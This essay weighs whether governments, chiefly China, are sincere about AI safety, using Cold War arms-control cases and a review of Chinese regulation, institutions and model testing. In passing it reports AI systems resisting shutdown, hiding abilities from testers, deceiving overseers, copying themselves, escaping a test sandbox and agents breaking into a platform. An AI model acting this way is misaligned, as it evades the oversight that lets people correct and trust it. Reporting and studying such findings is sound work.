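The Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015) summarises the political scientist Sebastian Rosato's argument that great powers can't learn enough about each other's intentions to trust each other. Only a handful of people know a state's plans, and they have reasons to hide or lie about them. Behaviour doesn't help much, because great powers rarely disarm, and the institutions they join have not usually penalised members for breaking the rules. Governments at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not agree on which weapons were defensive, and governments today would probably have the same trouble with AI models like Mythos.

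Rosato also argues that nobody can know future intentions, because leaders and circumstances change. In his 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, he applies the argument to five historical cases in which great powers supposedly trusted each other, and finds that they did not. According to Irfan's (2023) review, Rosato expects American mistrust of China to continue for the same reasons.

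In *Correspondence* (2015), Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to an earlier version of this argument. Kydd's model already offered one answer, which is that if a trustworthy government is always willing to risk a little more than an untrustworthy one, some first step will distinguish them, however deep the initial distrust. Yoder and Haynes go further and call it incoherent to say that rational states must assume the worst, because a rational state would not ignore a credible signal. They allow that real leaders might ignore one anyway.

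Rosato shows that states cannot be confident about each other's intentions, but cooperation may not require confidence. The trust threshold, the chance of sincerity above which cooperation is worthwhile, may be only 51 or 84 percent, depending on the payoffs. If being exploited is bad enough, however, cooperation again requires near-certainty. With a payoff of −20 for that outcome, the threshold rises to 95 percent, and no realistic signal would move an analyst that far from a prior of 30 percent. Someone who believes that the loser of the AI race would lose its independence can therefore accept all of Kydd's logic and still refuse to cooperate.

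Irfan raises a different problem for Rosato, which is how the intentions of individual leaders combine into the intention of a state. This could make motives harder to know, but it may also make them easier to know, because AI policy passes through ministries, regulators and companies, which leave behind budgets, rules and test results. It is much harder for leaders to keep all these records consistent with a lie than to keep their thoughts secret.

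Rosato's argument is strongest when it concerns future intentions. No act today can prove what a different president or party leader will want in 2035. The practical answer is to ask for less, such as a one-year agreement that either side can leave without having given up anything permanent.

### Five tests for the evidence

The theory suggests five questions to ask about any statement or action that supposedly shows a government's motives:

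1. Cost: What did the government give up, and would a strategic government have refused to give it up?
2. Audience: Whom was it addressing, and what could it gain from them? A warning in an internal Chinese document is better evidence than the same warning at a summit, unless officials expected a leak.
3. Timing: Did the concern appear before it became useful? A Chinese warning about AI accidents from before October 2022 cannot have been a bid for relief from chip controls that did not yet exist.
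4. Consistency: Does the government say much the same thing at home and abroad, and do its spending and its rules agree with what it says?
5. Conflict: What did it do when safety would have cost it ground against its rival? This is the best test for mixed motives, because a government that fears AI and a government that only wants an advantage will often do the same thing until the two aims conflict.

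## Earlier cases and experiments on judging a rival's sincerity

Officials have often had to judge whether a rival meant what it said about a shared danger. In a few cases, evidence from archives, inspectors and defectors later showed how accurate those judgments were, and both trust and suspicion were sometimes mistaken.

### Gorbachev's test moratorium

On July 30, 1985, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that his country would stop testing nuclear weapons from August 6 until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as a "mere propaganda ploy", as Time put it that winter.

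Reagan's officials had serious reasons for doubt. They said that Moscow had stopped testing only after deploying a new generation of warheads, that the United States still had warheads to test, and that nobody could verify a halt. Von Hippel (2013), a Princeton physicist who worked with Gorbachev's scientific advisers, recounts these objections in *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms-control advisers*. NATO specialists also believed that the Soviet Union had finished the tests it needed for two new land-based missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*. If they were right, the Soviet military gave up very little in the first few months, and a government interested only in publicity could have made the same offer.

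The objection about verification was weaker. In 1979 a seismic array in Norway had detected a 500-ton chemical explosion at the main Soviet test site, 4,000 kilometres away, during a large earthquake elsewhere. In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if Washington joined the moratorium. Reagan suggested that experts discuss verification, but the United States kept testing. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reports that when Gorbachev extended the moratorium again in August 1986, a State Department spokesman said a moratorium was "not in our security interests", an objection that would have applied even to a perfectly verified halt.

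FBIS (1986), the US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought Gorbachev had aimed the August extension mainly at Western critics of Reagan's refusal. He probably had, and Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019) credits the moratorium with a substantial effect on Western public opinion. But a leader who really wanted a test ban would have appealed to the same people, since they had the best chance of changing Reagan's policy.

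Historians can compare a larger proposal, Gorbachev's January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, with what both governments said about it in private. The National Security Archive (2016) published the American papers. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, called the plan "largely propaganda" and thought it was bait to stop the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme. Reagan wrote in his diary that some advisers wanted to label the plan a stunt and that he had refused: "If it is a publicity stunt it will be revealed by them."

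Adelman was partly right about the officials who drafted the plan. They thought Washington would almost certainly refuse and that its refusal would help Soviet propaganda. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, reasoned that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union could exploit its advantage in conventional weapons. But Gorbachev thought Reagan might agree, and by adopting the military's own draft, he forced the generals to support deep cuts. An American reading only the text could not have told whether the plan reflected Gorbachev's motives or Akhromeyev's.

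Gorbachev's next steps were harder to explain as publicity. In July 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, began setting up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. Many members of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership committee, disliked this one-sided openness. Gorbachev asked his adviser Evgeny Velikhov whether the project should go ahead, and Velikhov answered that the Americans were already there. Each extension of the moratorium also put the Soviet Union at a greater disadvantage, because the United States kept testing. In December 1986 Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986) proposed internally that the Soviet Union resume testing, and it did so on February 26, 1987, almost 19 months after it had stopped.

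Much stronger evidence came from the missile negotiations that year. In March 1987 the Americans proposed inspections at "any time and place", and the Soviets surprised them by accepting, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). Some in the Reagan administration had argued for such inspections because they wanted no agreement and thought the demand was unrealistic, The Foreign Service Journal (2012) recalls. Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December, nearly two and a half years after Gorbachev announced the moratorium. It required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American inspectors watched each time the Soviets destroyed missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

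Moscow also gained from the treaty, which removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. But Gorbachev also gave up 239 new SS-23 missiles, which Soviet officials said had too short a range for the treaty to cover, and his own officers criticised him heavily for it. A government that wanted only good publicity would probably have conceded much less.

Inspections also helped sort true accusations from false ones. The Pentagon had accused Moscow of building an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk and a laser for missile defence at Sary Shagan. The radar did violate an earlier treaty. The Soviet government opened it to an American delegation in 1987 and offered to dismantle it in 1988. At Sary Shagan in 1989, von Hippel and other visitors found a 20-kilowatt laser, which an American weapons expert dismissed as a toy after seeing the pictures. The United States was already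 testing a laser in the megawatt range.

Washington had mixed motives in these years too. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations talked about strategic stability, which means reducing each side's incentive to strike first, while using arms control to reshape the nuclear balance in America's favour. On this account, a Soviet official who suspected that talk of stability was partly a way to keep American advantages would have been right, but the treaties still removed thousands of weapons.

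### The biological weapons treaty

The Soviet Union's conduct over biological weapons is the best historical argument for suspicion. The United States announced the end of its offensive programme in November 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. Moscow opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with Washington. Together they removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification.

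The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972. A few months earlier, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet offensive programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. Once the treaty took effect in 1975, the programme violated it.

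The Soviet Union's signature on the Biological Weapons Convention was weak evidence of sincerity because, without inspections, a government that planned to cheat could sign as easily as one that planned to comply. Western officials became suspicious, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and when the United States pressed them, they accused it of harming the treaty.

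It remained unclear whether the Soviet Union was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected. He had directed one of the Soviet biological weapons programme's institutes in Leningrad. According to the Federation of American Scientists, his account revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Western experts first visited its sites in 1991, and the Russian government admitted the violation in 1992, twenty years after the convention was signed.

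Concealment worked for so long partly because the same laboratories and fermenters can make vaccines or weapons. Much of the work took place in an organisation called Biopreparat, whose institutes did some real civilian research. Employees without full clearance were told their institute was civilian or its work was purely defensive.

Gorbachev was in power for the last part of this deception. While he was accepting missile inspectors, his government told other countries that its biological programme was only defensive, and he repeated this claim to Western leaders in 1990. Historians disagree about how much he could have done, since the military and the secret police controlled much of what he learned. An American who had concluded from the INF Treaty that Gorbachev was honest about weapons in general would have been wrong. Similarly, if China or the United States were sincere about military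 AI, that would be little evidence that it was sincere about cyberattacks.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal secrets for commercial gain, or knowingly help anyone else do so. Sceptics in Washington suspected that China's promise was a formality meant to avoid the sanctions that Obama's officials were preparing.

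Nine months later, the American security company FireEye published the most detailed figures on what had happened, in *Redline Drawn* (2016). The report covered 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and listed 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them at American organisations. Intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

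The decline in these numbers began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so it does not prove that Beijing kept its word. FireEye suggested several other causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain, which may have stopped some hackers from freelancing. Public reports had exposed Chinese military hackers in 2013, and the US Justice Department had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, who oversaw that work at the department, pointed to the indictments when he discussed the decline.

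The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* raised the possibility that the hackers had also become better at hiding, and that some had moved to other targets. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. A critic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor doubted that FireEye's sample was large enough to show a trend.

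Some evidence favours a real change. According to Lawfare, the drop in attacks on American companies continued even in genetics, a priority in Beijing's economic plan. Hackers with new methods of hiding would have had strong reason to use them there. Still, 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between the agreement and June 2016, and in some cases FireEye could not tell whether the theft was commercial. A thief may want navigation software for a missile or for a commercial product, and the agreement banned only theft for commercial purposes.

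In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two more Chinese hackers, and American officials accused Beijing of breaking the agreement. Beijing denied it. Intrusions probably did fall, and the agreement may have helped to prolong the decline, but no later evidence has settled whether Xi intended to keep the promise or was waiting for American pressure to ease.

### Fear as an explanation

The security dilemma, which the political theorist John Herz named in 1950, can explain much hostile behaviour without assuming hostile intentions. Suppose neither of two states wants to attack, but neither can be sure of the other. One builds a weapon to defend itself. The other cannot tell whether the weapon is for defence or attack, so it builds one too. The first takes this as evidence of hostile intentions, and both end up less safe than before.

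Reagan thought of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) as a shield, while Gorbachev feared "strategic offensive weapons in space". Even a purely defensive shield could let its owner strike first without worrying about retaliation. Reagan repeatedly offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev refused to rely on the offer, saying that people in Moscow would call him a fool.

This dispute eased in 1987, though neither man had determined the other's motives. Soviet scientists had advised Gorbachev that cheap countermeasures would defeat SDI, and Congress had limited the program to research. With less to fear from it, Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on SDI as a condition for a missile treaty.

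Self-defence explains the other two cases less well. Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme just after the United States had abandoned its own. Superiors told some Soviet scientists that the Americans were still making such weapons, so fear may have motivated those scientists, but it does not seem to have started the programme. The scientists who proposed it in 1971 largely wanted money for research in molecular genetics, and some officials saw a chance to gain an advantage. Commercial hacking is even further from self-defence, because a company that steals the design of a rival's product is not responding to a threat from that rival.

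Xiao applies Herz's idea to AI, arguing that countries that stop cooperating out of fear often make everyone less secure, and that AI's complexity makes intentions especially hard to verify. This describes well what could happen between two frightened governments, but it assumes that both mainly want security, which is part of what suspicious people on each side dispute. A government that wanted to dominate the other would also have reason to say it was acting out of fear.

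### When nothing can count as good faith

John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, is the classic example of an official whose mind a rival could not change. *The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962) coded 3,584 statements about the Soviet Union from 434 of Dulles's public documents to measure how hostile, strong, successful and morally good he thought the country was.

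Dulles noticed when Soviet policy became less hostile, but his general opinion of the Soviet Union hardly improved, and he tended to describe it as weaker and less successful. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, he said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. Political scientists call this an inherent bad faith model, in which an observer takes a rival's hostile acts as confirmation of its hostility and its friendly acts as signs that it is weak or plotting.

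A fixed belief in bad faith keeps an analyst from learning from a rival's costly acts. The analyst in the earlier example began with a 30 percent chance that Beijing was sincere, and raised it to 77 percent after a costly act that was eight times more likely from a sincere government than from a strategic one. An analyst who assumes bad faith thinks a strategic Beijing would be just as likely to perform that act, to lull its rival. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the estimate stays at 30 percent however many such acts Beijing performs.

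In practice such an analyst usually does respond to hostile acts, which makes the reasoning inconsistent as well as rigid, because if threats are evidence against sincerity, their absence must be evidence for it. Suppose a sincere government would issue a threat in a given month with probability 0.20 and a strategic one with probability 0.40. If the analyst starts with a 30 percent estimate that the government is sincere, a threat should lower it to 18 percent, and a month without a threat should raise it to 36 percent.

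Dulles's interpretation had some basis, because weak states do have more reason to be conciliatory. An American who thinks Beijing talks about safety because it is short of chips makes a similar argument. That reading is legitimate as an explanation of a particular act, but it becomes a bad faith model when the analyst cannot name in advance anything a strategic rival would refuse to do.

Reagan avoided this mistake in early 1986. He could work out the details of Gorbachev's offer without believing him, because a government running a publicity stunt would eventually balk at the details. Moscow passed a similar test that American hardliners had unintentionally set by demanding inspections "anywhere, anytime."

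### Experiments on the same offer from different people

Psychologists have found a milder version of the same bias in people whose careers aren't tied to a rivalry. In 1986 Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a nuclear disarmament plan. It called for an immediate 50 percent cut in long-range weapons, followed by further cuts until none were left. The terms came from Gorbachev's January proposal, but the researchers varied what they told people about who had proposed them.

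| Supposed author | Share who thought the plan was even-handed or favoured the United States |
|---|---|
| Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

Ross called this reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it. Some discount is reasonable, since a rival may have noticed an advantage that an ordinary reader would miss, as Akhromeyev had with conventional weapons. But the plan would have left that advantage in place whoever proposed it, so respondents who liked it as Reagan's plan but would have disliked it as Gorbachev's had either overlooked a real problem or would have invented one. In a later experiment, Jewish Israelis rated an Israeli government proposal less favourably when they thought it came from Palestinians.

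An official can run the same check on an AI proposal by switching the country names. An American who rejects Beijing's proposal for a ceiling on model capability could ask whether the same terms would look equally unfair if Washington had proposed them.

In an experiment during the US-China trade war, Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong and co-authors found that the Chinese government could reduce its own public's disapproval of backing down by describing the outcome as a win. The American government could undermine that effort by also claiming a win, even when the United States was the one backing down, according to the university. A summit may therefore be harder to defend to the Chinese public if both leaders claim victory than if only Xi does.

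In paired survey experiments published in 2024, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested the common suggestion that people try to see the dispute from the other side. They found the kind of thinking that feeds a security dilemma among members of the public in both China and the United States, and taking the rival's perspective did not reliably correct it. The effect depended on what people already believed about the rival, and for some the exercise made matters worse. Someone who thinks Beijing wants to dominate Asia will imagine having that aim when they take Beijing's point of view. Abbe (2026) likewise warns in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for American security officials, that perspective taking and empathy carry risks, and urges the officials to learn more about how people in China tend to reason.

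The professionals who negotiate treaties may do better than members of the public. But officials usually decide in groups, and in another experiment that Kertzer describes, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed them less when new information arrived. Resolve is different from sincerity, but if the result carries over, a committee that begins by distrusting Beijing may need a larger concession to change its mind than any of its members would alone.

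### Why AI is a harder case

The INF Treaty worked as a test of sincerity partly because missiles are large and cannot be restored once destroyed. By some point in the 1990s, American inspectors had carried out 452 inspections and kept a permanent presence at a Soviet missile plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors could not verify the destruction of an AI model in the same way, because its parameters are a file, and a government could delete one copy in front of them and keep another. Unlike an underground nuclear test, a secret training run also makes no seismic signal that an array in Norway could detect, although the chips and data centres it needs are easier to find.

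In this respect AI resembles biology more than missiles. The same data centre can train a medical model or a military one, just as Biopreparat's institutes could house both civilian research and weapons work. Under those conditions the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for seventeen years, whereas most AI models are out of date within a year.

Private companies also matter much more in AI than they did in nuclear weapons. Gorbachev could stop every Soviet nuclear test by order, while Xi and Trump would each have to impose a pause on competing companies with investors to satisfy. If a company broke the rules, the other government would have to decide whether its rival had ordered the breach, tolerated it or failed to notice it. FireEye had this problem with Chinese hackers, who included soldiers, contractors, patriotic amateurs and criminals. It doubted that Beijing directed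 them all to the same extent.

Private groups can help as well. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council monitored a test site that the Reagan administration had no interest in monitoring. FireEye's records were the best public evidence on the 2015 agreement. For AI, though, much of the evidence about distillation comes from the accused companies' competitors.

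## China's conduct at home as evidence

A government's regulation of its own companies is usually better evidence of its fears than its diplomacy, because regulation imposes burdens at home and is not aimed mainly at foreigners. If Beijing's talk of AI safety were only a pretext, one would expect it to appear in documents that foreigners read and to have little effect on Chinese developers. A government that feared losing control of AI would probably also require its developers to address that risk, even if doing so slowed them down.

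China's actual conduct falls between these two. Its regulators describe loss of control in some detail, and a few state-backed institutions test for it, but its binding rules mostly cover other things.

### What Chinese law requires

| Measure | Date | Legal force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing of models before public launch | From 2023 | Binding | Political content, along with other harms |
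| AI Safety Governance Framework, three versions | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Guidance | Nearly every AI risk, including loss of control |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | No new duties for developers | Support for AI research, and risk monitoring |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Guidelines | Agents that fail or misbehave |
| Rule on AI companions | 2026 | Binding | AI partners for minors |
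| Registration before exporting listed technologies | October 2026 | Binding | Technology leaving China |
| New export bans and licences | Proposed October 2026 | Draft | Hacking tools and very large models, plus medicine and solar power |

China's filing requirement is a form of pre-release review, which many American safety advocates want for frontier models. But the standards behind it put "core socialist values" first. A government that cared only about political control would have created it too, so it is almost no evidence about whether Beijing fears rogue AI. It does show that Beijing can make companies delay releases when it cares enough about a risk. Beijing apparently has not used that power to require tests for loss of control, which suggests it considers this danger less urgent than forbidden speech.

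The rules of 2026 follow the same pattern. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes that year's tougher enforcement to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new sector-specific rules. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, reports in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that regulators also banned AI partners for minors. The newsletter also found that the revised Cybersecurity Law promises better risk monitoring but created no new binding obligations for developers.

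China's agent guidelines are the closest it comes to a rule on frontier risk. They require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and they leave final decisions to the user, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. They also list "operational loss of control" as a risk. The phrase could cover an agent that escapes its operators, but regulators probably meant more ordinary failures, such as an agent that deletes a company's files. Preventing those failures is good for business, so a government with no fear of catastrophe might have issued the same guidelines.

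### Official warnings about loss of control

In April 2025 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, held a study session on AI. According to the official summary, Xi told the members that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He gave up nothing by saying this, but the speech is somewhat better evidence of sincere concern than his speeches at summits. He was talking to his own officials, at a time when the Trump administration was mocking AI safety and the two governments had no AI talks under way, so safety language would not have won China concessions on chips.

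An earlier warning from regulators came in September 2024, when TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Only four months earlier, according to American accounts, a Chinese delegation in Geneva that included the Cyberspace Administration had dismissed such worries as academic.

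Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, added the possibility that AI could make a sudden leap in intelligence before seeking power. It also added a principle about preventing loss of control. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

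In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement and asks whether humans will still be able to foresee and control where the technology goes. One panel describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments into real computer systems. The committee also wants research on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks. Most American safety researchers would list the same concerns.

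A government that used AI safety only as strategic cover could have published all three versions. All three are guidance, as Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, confirmed for version 3.0 in an interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen added that regulators could still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Version 3.0 also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority. It comes with a complete English translation, so TC260 clearly expected foreign readers. It appeared ten days before Xi's visit to Washington, but the two earlier versions also came out in September, which makes the timing less suspicious.

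Version 3.0 has a long list of risks. Under computing infrastructure, TC260 includes one entry on "certain countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. An official Chinese list of AI safety risks that includes American chip controls would confirm many American suspicions. But a secure chip supply is part of *anquan*, the word in the Chinese title, and a government terrified of rogue AI would probably have listed the same thing.

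TC260 also warns that users of open-weight models can remove or weaken the safeguards, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. This warning is harder to explain as diplomacy because open-weight models are China's main AI export. A committee that only wanted to make China look responsible had little reason to draw attention to their worst weakness, though TC260 balanced the point by criticising closed models as opaque.

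Other official work treats the danger as less pressing. On November 24, 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page safety report. It gave loss of control over very advanced AI a medium-to-low priority, according to AI Safety in China. A ministry preparing to exploit the fear of rogue AI would be unlikely to let its own think tank rank the risk so low. The report fits better with a government that takes the danger seriously enough to study it but not to spend much on it.

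### CnAISDA

CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions, launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the most detailed account of the network and draws on dozens of interviews.

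CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The China Center for Information Industry Development is a more surprising member because it has little connection to AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association, and may be there to provide administrative support or to represent industry among the safety experts. The best-known individuals are Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet.

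The network mainly represents China in international discussions and also advises the government. The British and American institutes test frontier models, for instance to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. CnAISDA does not test models itself, although several of its members do. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget and no website in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article by the same three researchers.

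CnAISDA is very like what a government would set up if it only wanted to take part in foreign meetings. It has no Chinese-language website, although an organisation meant to change the behaviour of Chinese developers would need to address them in their own language. Singer and colleagues also think that government support for CnAISDA comes mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions. The Party had called in 2024 for an "AI safety supervision system", and many observers expected an institute that would test models at home, but CnAISDA has no power to slow any Chinese company down.

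The design has more innocent explanations. Canada and France also built their institutes from existing organisations, and a coalition saved Beijing from having to choose between rival institutions. The people involved are better evidence of sincerity than the organisation is. A small group of Chinese scientists has been concerned about advanced AI since the late 2010s, years before the chip controls, and spent years trying to get an official platform. The government may have given them one for reasons of its own.

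### Tests by Chinese institutions

The most thorough Chinese work on frontier risks has come from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing these risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The framework sets two thresholds for each risk. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses the red line is too dangerous to develop or release without a major change.

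The laboratory tested models in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception of overseers, self-copying, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the testers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, crossed it for deception or self-copying. No model crossed it for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. These mid-2025 results almost certainly understate what current models can do, especially in hacking.

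The laboratory released this work during a Shanghai conference that many foreigners attended, so it had an audience to impress. But it also used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, as AI Frontiers points out, which makes it easier for outsiders to repeat the tests and catch any exaggeration. The results were also not very alarming. The tests found no red line crossed, which makes them less useful to anyone trying to persuade Americans to slow down.

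CAICT has tested for a wider range of risks, including some that concern only the Chinese government. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models from three companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has found high risks in Chinese models but anonymised most of the results. CAICT's November report found that most coding models were poor at resisting attempts to use them for cyberattacks. These findings, published in Chinese, are embarrassing for China's own industry, and a government interested only in appearances would have had little reason to collect them. However, the anonymity spares the companies any pressure from customers.

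It is unclear how much these institutions will shape binding standards. In early 2026, TC260 appointed Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, to chair a new AI safety standards group. At its first meeting, on March 31, he asked members to anticipate frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. One of his deputies comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which probably defines a safe model differently. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a state-led benchmark announced in July 2026 was aimed at data leaks and hallucinations (invented facts).

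### More research, little disclosure

Concordia AI counts Chinese papers on the safety of frontier models. Its monthly count rose from about 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). In its spring 2024 report, Concordia AI had found nearly 15 a month. The rise since 2024 is too large to be noise, though comparing two single months can mislead, and Chinese researchers have been publishing more about AI in general.

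Chinese papers on AI safety are good evidence that Chinese scientists are interested in the subject, but rather weak evidence that Beijing is sincere about it. Most of the research groups are at universities, where scientists choose topics partly because they find them important and partly because other scientists will cite them. A government using safety talk as strategic cover would have no reason to stop this research.

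Companies have been slower to publish. Concordia found that five of ten leading developers had reported test results at least once in a year, but a count of individual models by the American research firm SemiAnalysis suggests less disclosure. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, and found model-specific results for only 31, or 3.6 percent. Nine of those results were available by launch. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

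The two counts are compatible because a company that publishes one set of results but releases dozens of models raises the first figure a lot and the second very little. The second also covers years when hardly anyone published such tests, and presumably many small models that pose no serious danger. Still, most releases come with nothing an outsider could check, though SemiAnalysis acknowledges that some companies may have tested in private.

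Chinese companies' safety promises have not done much to ease suspicion. The 17 companies that signed safety commitments in December 2024 could renew them in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not. None of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled them when AI Frontiers checked in 2025, though compliance was also patchy among companies elsewhere.

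DeepSeek has since provided more persuasive evidence by paying Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models and giving up control over the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the fee did not depend on them. A company that expected bad results and cared only about its image would have kept a veto. If "0813" is a date, as it usually is in DeepSeek's version names, the model was already more than three months old when the evaluation came out on November 26, which is late for a test meant to prevent harm.

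### Weak safeguards and scarce compute

Outside evaluations of Chinese AI have given poor results. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sealed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to The Straits Times. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates companies on their safety practices, gave a failing grade to DeepSeek, as well as to the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. The institute concluded that inadequate safety was a global problem.

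Concordia AI runs its own monitor of frontier models. In May it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed an important threshold, according to the summaries in Concordia's *AI Safety in China* (2026). Concordia deserves credit for publishing such findings while working closely with Chinese institutions.

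An American critic might take China's weak safeguards as proof that Chinese safety talk is empty. The usual reply is that a shortage of compute explains them. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes this shortage.

The chip shortage explains why a company that is months behind might skip extensive safety training, whatever its government believes. But testing a finished model takes far less compute than training one. Concordia AI, which is not a frontier developer with a large stock of chips, can do it. Publishing the results of tests already run takes essentially no compute. A lack of chips also doesn't explain xAI's failing grade, since xAI owns some of the largest AI data centres in the world. Commercial pressure better explains why companies don't publish safety results, and it exists in both countries.

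None of this excuses the government, which could require tests whatever companies prefer. It has already been willing to burden an industry short of chips with content rules. Most likely, Beijing worries about catastrophic risks but has so far put growth first. That is different from pretending to worry, though American negotiators may find it just as frustrating.

### Open weights and the new export rules

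At least seven Chinese developers now release highly capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI. If Beijing were very afraid of misuse, it would presumably stop some of these releases.

China gains a great deal from releasing AI models openly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists goodwill abroad, possible customers for Chinese cloud services, and pressure on American rivals' expensive products. Open release also gets around the chip shortage, since users run the models on their own hardware. A government would find these benefits hard to give up whether its motives were mixed or merely strategic.

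There is also a safety argument for releasing models openly. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the attack. More tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Beijing can therefore defend open release in good faith, at least for models that help defenders more than attackers.

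In October 2026 Beijing proposed its first export controls on frontier AI, in a draft covering 23 AI technologies. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and require licences for tools that help find security holes. The Commerce Ministry said that terrorists or other hostile groups might use such tools against critical infrastructure, and that AI must stay under human control. The draft also covers 12 solar technologies, which are unrelated to the risk of rogue AI but important to China's industrial lead.

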